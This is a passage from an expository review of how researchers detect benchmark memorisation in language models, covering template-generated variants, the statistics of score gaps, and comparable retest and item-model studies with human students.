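Singh and colleagues also came across direct signs of memorisation. Some discarded variants had altered numbers that made the original answer wrong, but models sometimes gave it anyway. A wrong answer that matches the original is much better evidence of memorisation than a wrong answer alone, and researchers can count such answers without further tests.

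### Differences that may be chance

Contest problems are scarce, so the tests are often small. *Putnam-AXIOM* contains 522 problems from the Putnam, a North American competition for university students. Gulati, Miranda and colleagues (2025) made variants of 100 of them and tested 21 models. OpenAI's o1-preview, the strongest, solved 51 of the originals and an average of 43 variants per set across five sets. The abstract reports a fall of 19.6 points for this model, but the results table shows a fall of 8.

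Suppose that, out of 100 pairs, a model solves only the original in 12 and only the variant in 4. Its accuracy is then 8 points higher on the originals, with a standard error of √(12 + 4 − 8²/100), or 3.9 points, so the 95% interval runs from just above zero to almost 16 points. The confidence intervals in the paper are narrower because they reflect only the variation between the five sets. All five sets use the same 100 templates, and as with clustered errors, drawing more instances from each template does not make up for having few templates.

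The pattern across models is more convincing. In the table, 18 of the 21 models did worse on the variants, two did equally well and one did better, with an average fall of 4.5 points. Chance would rarely produce this for one set of problems. But the models all took the same tests, so slightly harder variants would explain the pattern as well as memorisation would.

Whether a variant prevents memorisation also depends on what was changed. For 63 of the 100 problems, Gulati and colleagues changed only the variable names and the wording, so a model that has memorised the original answer can reuse it if it matches the variant to the original. The other 37 have new constants. In one of these, the solver counts the points of a square grid that a certain kind of spiral can never end on. The original grid runs from 0 to 2011 and the answer is 10,053, while the variant's grid runs from 0 to 4680 and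 the answer is 23,398. Both answers are 5n − 2, where n is the size limit, so a model that has memorised this formula can solve every instance.

Gulati and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the benchmark to see how contamination affects the gap between scores on the originals and the variants. The model's score rose from 23% to 80% on the originals and from 12% to 33% on the variants, so memorisation widened the gap from 11 points to 47. It also raised the score on the variants. Answers left unchanged in the variants may explain much of that increase, and some of it may come from remembered solution methods.

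### Lucky and unlucky instances

Even with a perfect template, the size of the gap depends on which instances the test-maker draws. Mondorf and colleagues measured this by searching for difficult instances instead of choosing them at random. Their templates include those of GSM-Symbolic, and they tested models from 2024.

To tell which instances are hard for a particular model, Mondorf and colleagues recorded the model's internal activity while it correctly answered 200 instances of a template. They then measured how far its activity on another instance departed from this pattern. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM-Symbolic, a wrongly answered instance departed further than a correctly answered one 80% of the time. The search starts with one instance, changes one slot at a time, keeps the 16 instances with the largest departures, and repeats this 15 times. For the median template, Llama-3.1-8B failed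 every kept instance after six rounds.

The table shows how much lower accuracy was on GSM-Symbolic than on the original GSM8K problems. The search column covers every instance the program examined during its search, and the random column covers an equal number of random draws.

| Model | Random instances | Instances from the search |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 9.7% | 17.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 2.2% | 9.0% |

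The choice of instances thus made the gap four times larger for Qwen-2.5-72B, although the templates and permitted values were the same. Llama-3.1-70B lost only 2.3% on the searched instances. A random sample is the right choice for estimating average performance, but the average is a poor guide to the worst cases.

The original problem may also be an unusually easy instance. If its author picked convenient numbers, a typical random variant will be harder, and even a model that has seen neither will score lower on the variant.

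The mistakes that Mondorf and colleagues describe seem to come more from unreliable working than from a failure to remember the problems. On moderately difficult instances, the models mostly made small arithmetic errors. On the hardest ones, their reasoning often went badly wrong. Training on difficult instances of other templates raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on withheld templates from 69.3% to 83.0%, while training on easier instances raised it only to 72.9%. The model can't have made these gains by memorising test instances or templates, because none of the test templates appeared in the training set.

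### Selecting variants that models fail

Some test-makers deliberately choose difficult variants. The gap between a model's scores on the original problems and on these variants then no longer estimates how much the model relied on memory.

Singh and colleagues filtered their rewritten problems with three models that they left out of the final evaluation. If all three agreed on a variant, the researchers kept it only if its vocabulary was moderately similar to the original's. At the standard filter setting, the 14 model configurations scored an average of 4.0 points lower on the rewritten GSM8K problems than on the originals. On GSM-Symbolic problems with new stories, they scored 8.3 points lower than on GSM8K, compared with 2.4 points lower on ordinary GSM-Symbolic. The losses grew as the filter became stricter. At the strictest setting, which discarded every variant on which the three models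 agreed, the average loss on GSM-Symbolic problems with new stories was about 28%.

New stories also leave the answer unchanged, so a model could still recall it if it had linked the answer to the numbers rather than to the story. Scores may therefore have fallen because models could no longer recall the answers, because hard variants were selected, or because the sentences were harder to follow. Paraphrasing alone lowered scores by an average of 1.2 points, so the new wording probably explains only a little of the fall.

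Singh and colleagues applied the same method to three other benchmarks. Accuracy fell by about 5% on one from 2022, hardly at all on one from 2024, and not at all on one from November 2025. This is what one would expect if older problems had appeared in more training data. But the three benchmarks cover different subjects, from sequences of events to descriptions of tables, so age is not the only possible reason.

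*Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?* (Sayeedi, Sayeedi and colleagues, October 2026) examined directly whether rewriting computing problems had made them harder. It used 12 pairs of problems that look alike but differ greatly in how much computation they need. For example, a program can quickly decide whether two colours are enough to colour the points of a network so that no linked points match. With three colours, the problem is NP-complete, a class for which nobody knows a method that stays fast as the problem grows. The easier problems belong to the class P.

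A language model rewrote each problem in up to ten rounds, until four other models failed to solve it. It could hide the usual terms, state limits indirectly, add constraints that made no difference, or make a hard problem appear to have an easy shortcut. After each round, a program ran the reference solution on the examples to confirm that the answers had not changed. Three students then compared 480 rewritten problems with the originals and judged 20 (4.2%) unfaithful, which Sayeedi and colleagues removed. If the unchecked problems have the same error rate, about 70 of the 2,114 in the benchmark are still faulty, far too few to explain the results.

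| Problems | Original wording | After the last rewriting | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 86.0% | 56.4% | 29.6 points |
| NP-complete | 61.4% | 41.9% | 19.5 points |

These are averages over 12 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The rewritten problems required the same amount of computation as the originals but were clearly harder to read, with statements averaging 378 words. Many of the programs' failures had little to do with the choice of method. On NP-complete problems, 44.1% of failures were crashes. Across both classes, nearly half the crashes came from malformed or cut-off code, and another 27.1% came from misreading the input format.

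Sayeedi and colleagues think models had recognised the textbook versions, and that part of the original difference between the two classes came from this. Some of the P results support this explanation. Models solved 94.0% of one group of logic problems in their original wording and lost 48.6 points once the familiar phrases were removed. But the P problems also started from higher scores and went through more rounds of rewriting, an average of 6.6 compared with 5.0 for the NP-complete problems. Both differences would make the P scores fall further even without memorisation.

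### Variants that need a different method

Changing the numbers in a problem tests whether a model remembers the answer. A test-maker can also check whether the model is applying a remembered method by changing the problem so that the method no longer works. *ALGOBENCH* (Song, Cai and Zhao, 2026) did this with 300 programming contest problems.

Song and colleagues changed existing problems and accepted a variant only if the original solution failed on it and a new solution passed their checks. They accepted 598 of 1,212 candidates. To illustrate this kind of change, suppose a program has to add up many different stretches of a long list. It can calculate a running total once and then find the sum of any stretch with one subtraction. If the numbers in the list can change between questions, each change makes many of the stored totals wrong. The program then needs a different way of organising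 the data, so a model that recognises the original problem and uses running totals will fail.

Scores fell sharply, but these variants often require a more advanced method, so the fall can be explained without memorisation. Models succeeded less often the more the new algorithm differed from the old one (correlation −0.67). The amount of shared wording mattered less.

Song and colleagues compared source problems of different ages. On problems published in 2020, GPT-4o solved 82.4% of the originals and 44.2% of the variants. On problems from 2024, it solved 63.8% of the originals and 40.7% of the variants. The gap between originals and variants was 38.2 points for the 2020 problems and 23.1 points for the 2024 problems.

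GPT-4o came out in May 2024, so it had less opportunity to learn from the newer problems. Most of the remaining 23.1 points plausibly reflects harder variants, and some or all of the other 15.1 points plausibly reflects memory of older problems. The older problems may also have been easier, which would raise GPT-4o's score on the originals. Its nearly constant score on the variants is weak evidence against this, because variants that need a new algorithm aren't necessarily as easy or hard as the problems they came from.

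The exact figures may be unreliable because the paper's tables disagree. In one, GPT-4o scores 76.9% on the originals and 50.0% on the variants, while in another it scores 72.7% on both. Parts of the analysis also use only 11 problems, so each problem changes a score by about 9 percentage points.

GPT-4o's failures provide more direct evidence of template memorisation. Song and colleagues sorted 400 of its failed programs by cause. In 42.3% of them, the model had used the algorithm from the original problem, although it no longer worked. Only 9.0% failed because of ordinary programming mistakes. Showing a model the original problem as an example sometimes increased this copying. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the share of failures that reused the old algorithm rose from 3.6% to 30.0%.

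### Newer models

The table shows how OpenAI's models did on several of these tests. The years are when the models came out, and the VAR-MATH row uses the loose score.

| Model | Test | Originals | Variants | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview (2024) | Putnam-AXIOM | 51.0% | 43.0% | 8.0 |
| o3-mini (2025) | RV-Bench, MATH half | 97.4% | 92.5% | 4.9 |
| o4-mini-high (2025) | VAR-MATH, AIME 2025 | 93.4% | 87.0% | 6.4 |
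| GPT-5, medium effort (2025) | GSM-Symbolic | – | – | 1.3 |
| GPT-5, medium effort (2025) | GSM8K with new stories | – | – | 2.6 |
| GPT-5.4 (2026) | ALGOBENCH | 92.3% | 55.8% | 36.5 |

Changing names and numbers now lowers strong models' scores only slightly, especially on easy problems. On AMC 2023, DeepSeek-R1 and three other leading models of 2025 solved all the originals and between 98.2% and 99.8% of the variants. Part of the improvement is a ceiling effect. A model that can solve nearly every problem of a certain kind doesn't need remembered answers, so it may show almost no gap between originals and variants even if it has seen the whole test.

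Variants that require a new method still caused large falls in the scores of models from 2025 and 2026, but the prompt also made a big difference. When Song and colleagues told GPT-5.4 to reason before writing the program, its score on the ALGOBENCH variants rose from 55.8% to 69.9%. The same instruction raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 56.5% to 74.1%. Without it, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 86.5% on the original problems.

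The newest results are from Sayeedi and colleagues (October 2026). GPT-5.6 Sol solved 94.4% of the rewritten P problems and 68.4% of the rewritten NP-complete ones. Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 90.5% and 62.6%. The averages for all 12 models were 63.8% and 35.4%, so the strongest models did much better than average on rewritten problems. They scored so high on the P problems that rewriting can't have lowered their scores there by much.

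### What a small gap cannot tell apart

Suppose two models each solve 90% of a benchmark's original problems. The first solves 5% by recalling the answer, 75% with templates learned for these particular problems, and 10% by general reasoning. The second solves 5% by recall, 10% with such templates, and 75% by general reasoning. Variants with new numbers make the recalled answers useless, so both models score 85% on them, 5 points below their original score.

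The gap correctly measures instance memorisation but doesn't show how the two models differ, because a stored template works as well on the variants as on the original. Drawing a million more instances would make the 5-point estimate more precise but still wouldn't distinguish the models.

Training on test problems can leave almost no gap between a model's scores on those problems and on ones it hasn't seen. After Olmo 3 trained on half of the MuSR mysteries, it scored almost the same on both halves, so comparing them would not have revealed the contamination.

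A large gap between scores on the originals and the variants can come from awkward numbers, faulty templates or a deliberate search for failures, as well as from memorisation. Researchers can narrow down the causes by giving the same pairs of problems to a model released before the originals were published. That model cannot have memorised the originals, so any gap it shows must come from the variants or from chance. If a newer model shows a clearly larger gap on the same pairs, memorisation becomes a much more likely explanation. However, the older model must be able to solve a fair number of the problems, and often it can't on difficult contests.

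## Human test-takers who have seen a variant before

When a model scores lower on variants than on the original problems, this may be because the variants are harder. Experiments with people can avoid this problem by giving groups different practice problems and then the same final test, so that any difference in scores comes from the practice. Examination bodies care about the result because they also generate questions from templates, and candidates tell others what they have seen.

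### Item models in examinations

Test developers call a template an item model. Liu, Murch and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Generation and Validation of Isomorphic Physics Problems with GenAI*, built item models for a university physics course, with a language model doing much of the writing. In one of them, something drags or pushes an object across a rough surface at constant speed. One version has a traveller pulling a backpack along an asphalt road, and another has a dog pulling a sled over ice. When the pull is upward at an angle θ, the solution is:

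> force = μ × m × g ÷ (cos θ + μ × sin θ)

Here m is the object's mass, g is the acceleration due to gravity, and μ measures the friction between the object and the ground. The student has to find the force, the mass or μ from the other values. With ten scenes, three possible unknowns and whole-degree angles from 10 to 60, this item model gives 10 × 3 × 51 = 1,530 problems without varying the mass or the friction. The same equation solves all of them, apart from a change of sign when the force points downward.

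Developers need to know which changes make an item harder. *Introducing a Computerized Figural Memory Test Based on Automatic Item Generation* describes the usual procedure. The developer first changes the radicals, the features that affect difficulty, to produce parent items of varying difficulty. The developer then creates a family of items from each parent by changing only incidentals, such as the backpack and the sled. Gierl, Zhou and Alves, in *Developing a Taxonomy of Item Model Types to Promote Assessment Engineering*, call the members of such a family isomorphs.

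The distinction can save money. An examination body normally has to try out every new item on people to find out how hard it is. If isomorphs are equally hard, it only has to try out the item model. In *Automatic- and Transformer-Based Automatic Item Generation*, a review of the field, Sommer and Arendasy (2025) report that generators in practical use have 6 to about 60 item models with different combinations of radicals. As with AI benchmarks, solving thousands of items may therefore require only a few dozen methods.

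Experts are often poor at telling radicals from incidentals by intuition. Sommer and Arendasy report that the correlation between experts' predictions of difficulty and measured difficulty ranges from below 0.1 to 0.8. Developers do better when they base the radicals on a tested theory of how people solve the items. In most studies that took this approach, the radicals explained between 49% and 80% of the variation in difficulty.

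Liu, Murch and colleagues checked whether their versions were equally hard by using 20 sets of problems in exams with more than 220 students. In 15 of the sets, they found no significant difference between versions. But each version had only about 5 to 20 answers. With ten answers each, equally hard versions would typically differ from the average by about 14 percentage points through chance alone, so the test could easily miss a moderate difference. One set contained three problems that students found much harder than the rest. All three involved a thin ring attached at the pivot of a rotating rod, which seems to make people forget a necessary step. Someone writing an item model might well have assumed that the choice between a ring and a disk wouldn't affect difficulty.

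### One earlier look at a similar question

The Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs the GRE, an American admission test for graduate study, worried that candidates might memorise rules that work only for one item model (a question template) without understanding the mathematics. Its researchers give the example of a candidate who adds the two numbers whenever a question mentions jelly beans.

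To measure how much one variant helps with another, Morley, Bridgeman and Lawless (2004), in *Transfer Between Variants of Quantitative Items*, gave 406 undergraduates two tests of 27 questions. Everyone took the same second test, which consisted of retired GRE questions. For each of these, the first test contained one of three kinds of counterpart:

- A close variant required the same mathematics but had different names, numbers or settings.
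- A look-alike kept the appearance of the question but required different mathematics. Both might be about Mary and her bike, for example.
- A matched question came from the same area of mathematics and was about equally hard, but was otherwise unrelated.

The researchers divided the second test into three sets of nine questions and assigned students at random to different combinations. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on the second test, adjusted for differences in ability.

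| Counterpart in the first test | Set A | Set B | Set C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close variant | 74.8% | 68.8% | 62.8% | 68.8% |
| Matched question | 76.9% | 63.6% | 58.1% | 66.2% |
| Look-alike | 70.2% | 56.0% | 53.7% | 60.0% |

Compared with a matched question, a close variant raised scores by about 5 points in two of the sets and made no significant difference in the third. A look-alike lowered scores by 4 to 8 points, although the smallest drop was just short of significance. On average, the drop from a look-alike was more than twice the gain from a close variant. Many students must have chosen a method partly by what the question looked like, even though the instructions had warned them that a resemblance might not help.

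Some students also received explanations of the questions they got wrong on the first test. The explanations made no significant difference to their scores on the second test, so briefly seeing a correct solution was apparently not enough to teach them a reusable method.

Morley and colleagues suggest writing item models in pairs, so that each produces look-alikes of the other's questions. A candidate who sees Mary and her bike would then have no reason to prefer one method. The published averages show only that look-alikes lowered scores on the questions they resembled. Morley and colleagues also conclude that look-alikes interfered with the benefit of close variants, but the averages do not establish this because they combine students whose first test included look-alikes with students whose first test did not.

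### Taking a test again

People who retake a test have already seen a whole set of items, so their gains on the identical test can be compared with gains on a different version. Sommer and Arendasy summarise several meta-analyses of cognitive tests. On average, scores rose by 0.37 to 0.42 standard deviations when people took the identical test again, and by 0.22 to 0.23 when they took a different version. A gain of 0.4 would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 66th, and a gain of 0.22 to about the 59th.

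However, if the new version differs from the old one only in surface features, the gain is often almost as large as with the identical test. This is the closest human equivalent of changing the names and numbers in a template. Most of the gain on these tests evidently did not depend on remembering particular items.

Sommer and Arendasy favour the explanation that people learn which solution strategy works best for each type of item. They can do this while taking the test, even with little or no feedback. The gains seem limited to the narrow abilities the items require, rather than broader ones such as general intelligence. This resembles generator-specific learning in language models and explains why the review treats a leaked item model as a threat to every item it can produce.

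In a meta-analysis discussed in *The Impact of Situational Test Anxiety on Retest Effects*, Scharfen and colleagues found that scores rose until about the third test and then seemed to level off.

Results from professional exams are more mixed. *Repeat Testing Effects on Credentialing Exams* found that candidates retaking an exam they had failed gained no more if they got the identical exam than if they got a different but equivalent one. When they met a question they had answered wrongly the first time, they chose the same wrong answer 68% of the time. But Zhou and Cao (2020) found in *Does Retest Effect Impact Test Performance of Repeaters in Different Subgroups?* that on another professional test, candidates who took the same form twice tended to gain more than those who took two different forms.

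### Giving students the questions in advance

To make exams more secure, Zhongzhou Chen, a physicist at the University of Central Florida, has tried giving students a large bank of similar problems in advance and then drawing an exam problem from that bank. If the bank is big enough, learning the physics should take less effort than memorising all the solutions.

Chen and colleagues also set students a similar problem that was not in the bank, to see how much access to the bank helps. The table shows the percentage of students who solved each problem.

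| Study | Problems in the bank | Problem from the bank | Similar problem from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, *Assessing introductory physics students using large open item bank* | – | 23% | 19% |
| Liu, Xie and Chen (2025), *Towards actionable recommendations for exam preparation using isomorphic problem banks* | 44 | 44% | 33% |
| Frederick and Chen (2024), *Comparing student performance on a multi-attempt asynchronous assessment*: calculation | 44 | 42% | 30% |
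| Frederick and Chen: concepts | 21 | 61% | 34% |

*Reforming Physics Exams Using Openly Accessible Large Isomorphic Problem Banks* reports differences of 5 to 10 points in two other comparisons of this kind, about as large as the differences between versions in the same bank. Some of these studies may have used the same exams, so they may not be fully independent.

The exam was still hard for students with access. In Chen's first trial, more than three quarters of them failed a type of problem they could have practised as often as they liked. But a gap of 11 or 12 points is not negligible, and it may understate the benefit of practice, because the outside problem in the study by Liu, Xie and Chen, which was about a bungee jumper instead of an object on a ramp, involved slightly easier mathematics.

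The gap was by far the largest for the conceptual questions. These asked students to choose from a list which parts of a process conserve momentum and which conserve energy, with no calculation. The students had practised on a quiz that allowed up to seven attempts, each with newly drawn problems. Frederick and Chen suggest that what students learned was specific to the problem format and that some may have memorised answers. The bank of conceptual questions was less than half the size of the bank of calculation problems, which would have made memorising easier.

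Liu, Xie and Chen tested for memorisation more directly by checking whether students did better if they had practised the exact problem that came up in the exam. They trained a program to predict each student's result from practice records. The number of problems practised was by far the most useful predictor, especially whether it exceeded ten. Knowing whether the student had practised the identical problem added almost nothing to the predictions, which the researchers take as evidence that the bank discouraged rote learning.

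That evidence is weaker than it sounds. A simple comparison found that students who solved the exam problem were more likely to have met it in practice. But students who practise more are also more likely to come across any given problem, so the program could have used either fact to account for the same advantage. The study covered 159 students, and only six of them had spent more than 70 seconds on the identical problem. For the outside problem, the program's predictions were right 65% of the time, while predicting that every student would fail would have been right 67% of the time. Students' practice in the bank was therefore little help in predicting who could solve even a closely related problem.

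In the newest trial, Liu, Murch and colleagues gave students access to all 20 of their problem sets one to three weeks before the exams. Students solved 71.4% of the problems on average, which the instructor considered comparable to scores on similar problems in earlier, conventional exams. This suggests that access to the problems did not inflate scores much, but the trial had no problems from outside the sets for comparison.

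These effects may be modest partly because beginners do not recognise that two problems are alike. A student who sees 44 variants as 44 different problems has much more to memorise. *Reliable isomorphic physics problem generation with large language models* (2026) notes that researchers usually judge whether problems are equivalent from an expert's point of view, while novices rely heavily on surface features. In *Using Isomorphic Problems to Learn Introductory Physics*, Lin and Singh (2016) gave 362 students a solved problem to study and then an equivalent one to solve, with various kinds of help in seeing the similarity. Most students identified the right principles, but many needed more help to apply them correctly.

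### A few variants or a few million

The small gains in these studies are weak evidence that variants protect tests of language models, because a model can see many more variants than these students did. Each student in the ETS experiment saw one close variant of a question, and each bank in Chen's courses held at most a few dozen problems. A model can train on thousands of instances of one template. The agent that Elkoussy and Perez trained on 300 examples of 15 templates, an average of 20 per template, gained about 63 points on new instances of those templates. The ETS students gained about 5 points at best. This comparison is only rough, because the two tasks are very different and the model attempted its examples repeatedly and received a reward for success.

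The argument for open problem banks also depends on the limits of human memory. Memorising 44 solutions is hard for a student with a week to prepare, but they would take up a negligible share of the capacity of a model with billions of parameters. A bank that is impractical for students to memorise may therefore offer almost no protection against memorisation by a model that has trained on it.

Models also have an advantage over the candidates who repeated their wrong answers, because those candidates had seen only the questions. Benchmark problems often appear online with their solutions, and a generator supplies a correct answer with every instance, so a developer who trains a model on the generator's output also trains it on the correct answers.

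The findings on surface changes are more likely to apply to models, because they do not depend on how much a person can remember. People kept most of their gains on a retest when only surface details of the items changed, and a model that has learned a template's solution steps can also apply them to new names and numbers. Look-alike problems exposed students who relied on appearance, just as the programming problems in ALGOBENCH exposed models that reused an old algorithm where it no longer worked. A single misleading example in an earlier test was enough to reveal this habit in the ETS students.

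## Comparisons that tell memorised instances from memorised templates

The ETS researchers could separate the effects of close variants and look-alikes because they decided which questions each student saw first. Test-makers rarely control what a model trains on, but they can publish part of a benchmark, withhold the rest, and later compare a model's scores on the two parts. What they withhold determines whether this comparison detects memorised instances, memorised templates or generator-specific learning.

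### Three comparisons

The simplest comparison is between published instances and new ones generated from the same templates with fresh random seeds. A program picks the values in both sets, so neither has the convenient numbers that people tend to choose. If a model does better on the published set by more than chance would explain, it has very probably memorised some of those instances. If it does equally well on both, it may have the skill being tested, or it may have memorised the templates.

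To detect template memorisation, the test-maker has to withhold whole templates, as Ye and colleagues did when they split iGSM's solution templates by hash. Ideally, the test-maker writes all the templates first and then chooses at random which ones to publish, because templates written later might be harder. The published templates should also be tested with fresh instances, so that memorised answers don't raise the model's score on them. If the model does clearly better on the published templates than on the withheld ones, it has probably memorised some of them. Even a model that does equally well on both may still have learned patterns that recur across the generator's templates.

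To detect those habits, a test needs problems from another source that require the same skill. A gap between scores on the two sources is harder to interpret, because the outside problems may be more difficult or need a slightly different skill. Spiesberger and colleagues had this trouble with their control benchmarks. The absence of a gap is better evidence of a general skill than either of the other comparisons can give, unless the model has also trained on the outside source or the two sources share the same habits.

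As with originals and variants, an older model that cannot have trained on the generator can serve as a control for differences in difficulty. Suppose the older model scores 70% on the published templates and 62% on the held-out ones, while a newer model scores 90% and 75%. The held-out templates seem to be about 8 points harder, so the other 7 points of the newer model's 15-point drop would be due to memorisation.

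### A worked example

Suppose a test-maker writes 50 arithmetic templates, including the pencil template, and publishes 40 of them with some instances. An outside textbook provides more problems. All the sets are equally hard, and a model without special preparation solves 40% of each. The table shows how four prepared models would do.

| What the model has learned | Published instances | Fresh instances | Held-out templates | Textbook problems |
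|---|---|---|---|---|
| The published answers | 100% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| All 40 published templates | 100% | 100% | 40% | 40% |
| The generator's habits | 90% | 90% | 90% | 40% |
| Arithmetic in general | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Fresh instances expose only the model that stored answers. Held-out templates also expose the model with 40 stored templates. One of them produces this problem:

> A library has 5 shelves of 12 books and lends out 18 books. How many books are left?

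None of the stored solutions fits, so the model is no better at this than it was before. The model that learned the generator's habits has no stored solution either, but it can use all the numbers in order and pick an operation for each step from the nearby words, which gives 5 × 12 − 18 = 42. The same approach fails on a problem from the textbook:

> Pencils cost $2 a box. Maya buys 3 boxes of 8 pencils and shares the pencils equally among 6 children. How many pencils does each child get?

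Using every number in order gives 2 × 3 × 8 ÷ 6 = 8, but the correct answer is 4. The wrong answer is a whole number, like all the generator's answers, so nothing about it would indicate the error to the model.

### Gaps that researchers have measured

*Cycle-Consistent Neural Explanation of Formal Verification Certificates* (2026) includes a small test with held-out templates. Its model explains certificates, the records a program produces when it checks whether a system meets a requirement. The certificates fell into 12 categories with four templates each. The researchers trained the model on three templates per category and tested it on the fourth, rotating until each template had been held out. The model's explanations were sound 82.4% of the time on held-out templates, compared with 90.0% on familiar ones.

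The paper concludes that the model had learned more than templates, partly because it still beat the best general-purpose language model by 6.3 points. That lead is weak evidence about memorisation, but the small drop does support the conclusion. However, the templates in a category seem to differ mainly in phrasing, so the test shows that the model can handle new wording but not whether it can work out a new kind of solution.

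Zhang and colleagues drew logic problems from the same space in two ways, which allowed an unusually clean comparison between sources, and their model failed the test. Models have done better in newer experiments with outside benchmarks. In *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026), reinforcement learning on generated logic problems raised a model's average score on outside benchmarks from a baseline of 49.4%. With equal amounts of training, the gain grew from 2.3 points for the simplest logical language to 6.3 for the richest. Yet on the generator's own problems, the models' accuracy fell to chance when the reasoning was about three times as deep as in training.

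*Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-hop Reasoning* (2026) found that training on generated problems improved models' performance on real-world questions that require combining several facts. The generated problems had no facts in common with the test questions, so the models cannot have improved by remembering facts. Both experiments show that some of what models learn from a generator is useful elsewhere. But scores on the generator's own problems may have risen much more, so they may overstate how much of that useful learning took place.

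*PuzzleCraft* (2025) reports the opposite result for image puzzles, such as jigsaws and rotated pictures. Training on one kind of puzzle improved results on that kind but not on the others, where models sometimes did worse than before. Training on a mixture helped. But reassembling a jigsaw and judging a rotation may be different skills, in which case the lack of transfer would not be evidence of generator-specific learning.

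### An experiment that publishes its answers

One researcher is trying to get a benchmark into training data on purpose. *PARAMETR-Bench* (Theiner, 2026) generates data-analysis problems for AI agents, which can run Python programs and look at images but have no internet access. Theiner, a particle physicist, wrote four main tasks:

- Find how the brightness of Cepheids, a type of pulsating star, depends on how fast they pulsate.
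- Estimate the Hubble constant, the rate at which the universe expands, from data on invented galaxies.
- Reconstruct the paths of electrons and positrons in a simulated detector to find the mass of the particle that produced them.
- Read the frequency of a power supply from Lissajous figures, the looping curves that two combined oscillations trace.

A random seed determines the data. The Hubble constant and the particle's mass change between instances, so an agent can't succeed by quoting a textbook value.

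The answers have many parts, so they can't be graded by a single final number. Theiner therefore also wrote templates for the grading criteria, and calls them "metarubrics". One checks whether the agent found the right redshift (a measure of how much a galaxy's light has stretched) for a particular galaxy. The generator fills in the galaxy's name, the correct value and the permitted range from the data it used to build the problem. A language model then marks each criterion as passed or failed.

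Theiner has published the input data, the instructions and the grading criteria with the correct answers for random seeds 10 to 13 at the hardest setting. Theiner hopes companies will collect these files from the web and train on them. A second set, also with four seeds for each task, remains private. In May 2026, four models were tested on both sets, and the best scored roughly 50 to 70%. Theiner plans to repeat the comparison in about a year. If a newer model does clearly better on the public set than on the private one, it was probably trained on the published files.

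The experiment is small, with only 16 instances per set (four random seeds for each of four tasks). Suppose that scores on instances of the same task have a standard deviation of 25 points. The average of a set then has a standard error of 25/√16 = 6.25 points, and the difference between two sets has a standard error of 6.25 × √2, or about 8.8 points. A gap must be about 2.8 standard errors, or 25 points, to be detected 80% of the time at the usual 5% significance level. A real gap of 10 points would be statistically significant only about a fifth of the time, and detecting it 80% of the time would take about 98 instances per set.

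Each set has about 1,900 grading criteria, but they can't be treated as independent, because an agent that misreads an image early on may fail many later criteria as a result. If instance scores vary by 25 points around an average of 60%, each set is only as informative as about 60 independent yes-or-no questions. Treating all 1,900 criteria as independent would wrongly suggest that the comparison could detect a gap as small as 4.5 points.

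Theiner can draw more private instances at any time, but the public set stays at 16 unless Theiner publishes more. Even with unlimited private instances, the comparison could reliably detect only gaps of about 17.5 points or more. Subtracting the difference between the sets in the 2026 results would help if most of the variation comes from some instances being harder than others, but it would help less if the variation comes from models doing better on some attempts than on others.

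A more sensitive test would be to ask a new model for the redshifts of the published galaxies without giving it any data. The galaxies are invented and their redshifts are random, so a model that repeatedly gave the right values would almost certainly have memorised them.

The scores might show no gap because the files never entered the training data, because they appeared there too rarely for the model to memorise them, or because the test missed a moderate effect. The model may also have learned how to do the four tasks. The generator's code is public and both sets use the same tasks, so a model with a stored procedure for fitting particle tracks would do equally well on both. To test for template memorisation, Theiner would have to withhold some tasks as well as random seeds.

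### Changing the rules of arithmetic

Some test-makers change the rules a solver must follow, so that familiar knowledge gives the wrong answer. *MATHEMAGIC* (O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues, 2025) does this with calculations from GSM8K. Its generator applies one of nine changes, such as making the plus sign mean multiplication, adding a constant to every result, or reversing the digits of all the numbers. With reversed digits, 15 + 7 becomes 51 + 7 = 58, which is reversed to give 85. A random seed selects the calculations and details such as the constant. The prompt either explains the rule or gives examples from which the model has to infer it.

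The table shows the percentage of correct answers for four models from 2024 and 2025.

| Model | No rule or examples | 8 examples | 512 examples | Rule only | Rule and 512 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 19.8 | 73.3 | 87.2 | 83.7 | 96.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.8 | 40.3 | 47.2 | 71.4 | 76.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 19.8 | 40.8 | 51.1 | 81.7 | 81.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.0 | 29.1 | 38.7 | 63.5 | 72.2 |

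The first column is close to 20% because ordinary arithmetic gives the right answer to about a fifth of the questions. For example, 12 + 30 with reversed digits becomes 21 + 3 = 24, which reverses to 42, the same answer as ordinary addition.

O'Brien and colleagues generated five test sets of 405 questions from different random seeds. Each model's scores mostly varied by 1 to 3 points between sets, about as much as chance would produce in tests of this size. This shows that the sets are equally hard, as a comparison with fresh instances requires, but it is not evidence that the benchmark resists memorisation, because none of the models had trained on one set before being tested on another.

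With few examples, models often wrongly gave the result of ordinary arithmetic, and for swapped or reversed digits Qwen2.5-72B still often did so after 512 examples. Changed rules therefore reveal when a model falls back on what it already knows. *A Cost That Practice Accuracy Hides* (2026) similarly found that models trained on new rules often went back to the familiar law when a problem required them to combine the rules. Some of these models had also picked up a habit from training texts that drew on worked solutions. They mentioned such a solution in 76 to 85% of their answers, even though the problems came without one.

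O'Brien and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B on their generator, with 2,500 sets of examples for each rule. After training on all nine rules, its accuracy on new instances rose by 55.1 points for negated results but fell by 21.4 points for swapped digits. They then trained it on eight rules at a time and tested it on the ninth. Accuracy on the held-out rule rose by 31.3 points for negation, changed by only 0.4 points for remainders, and fell by 25.5 points for swapped digits.

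They conclude that the model memorised superficial patterns. This is plausible, but all the training data came from a single random seed. If that seed also fixed which two digits were swapped, the model may have learned to swap only that pair, which would be wrong in most other test sets. Training on many random seeds would be a fairer test of whether a model can learn the generator's rules. There are only nine rules, so a model might well learn them all, and a lasting benchmark of this kind would need new rules as well as new numbers.

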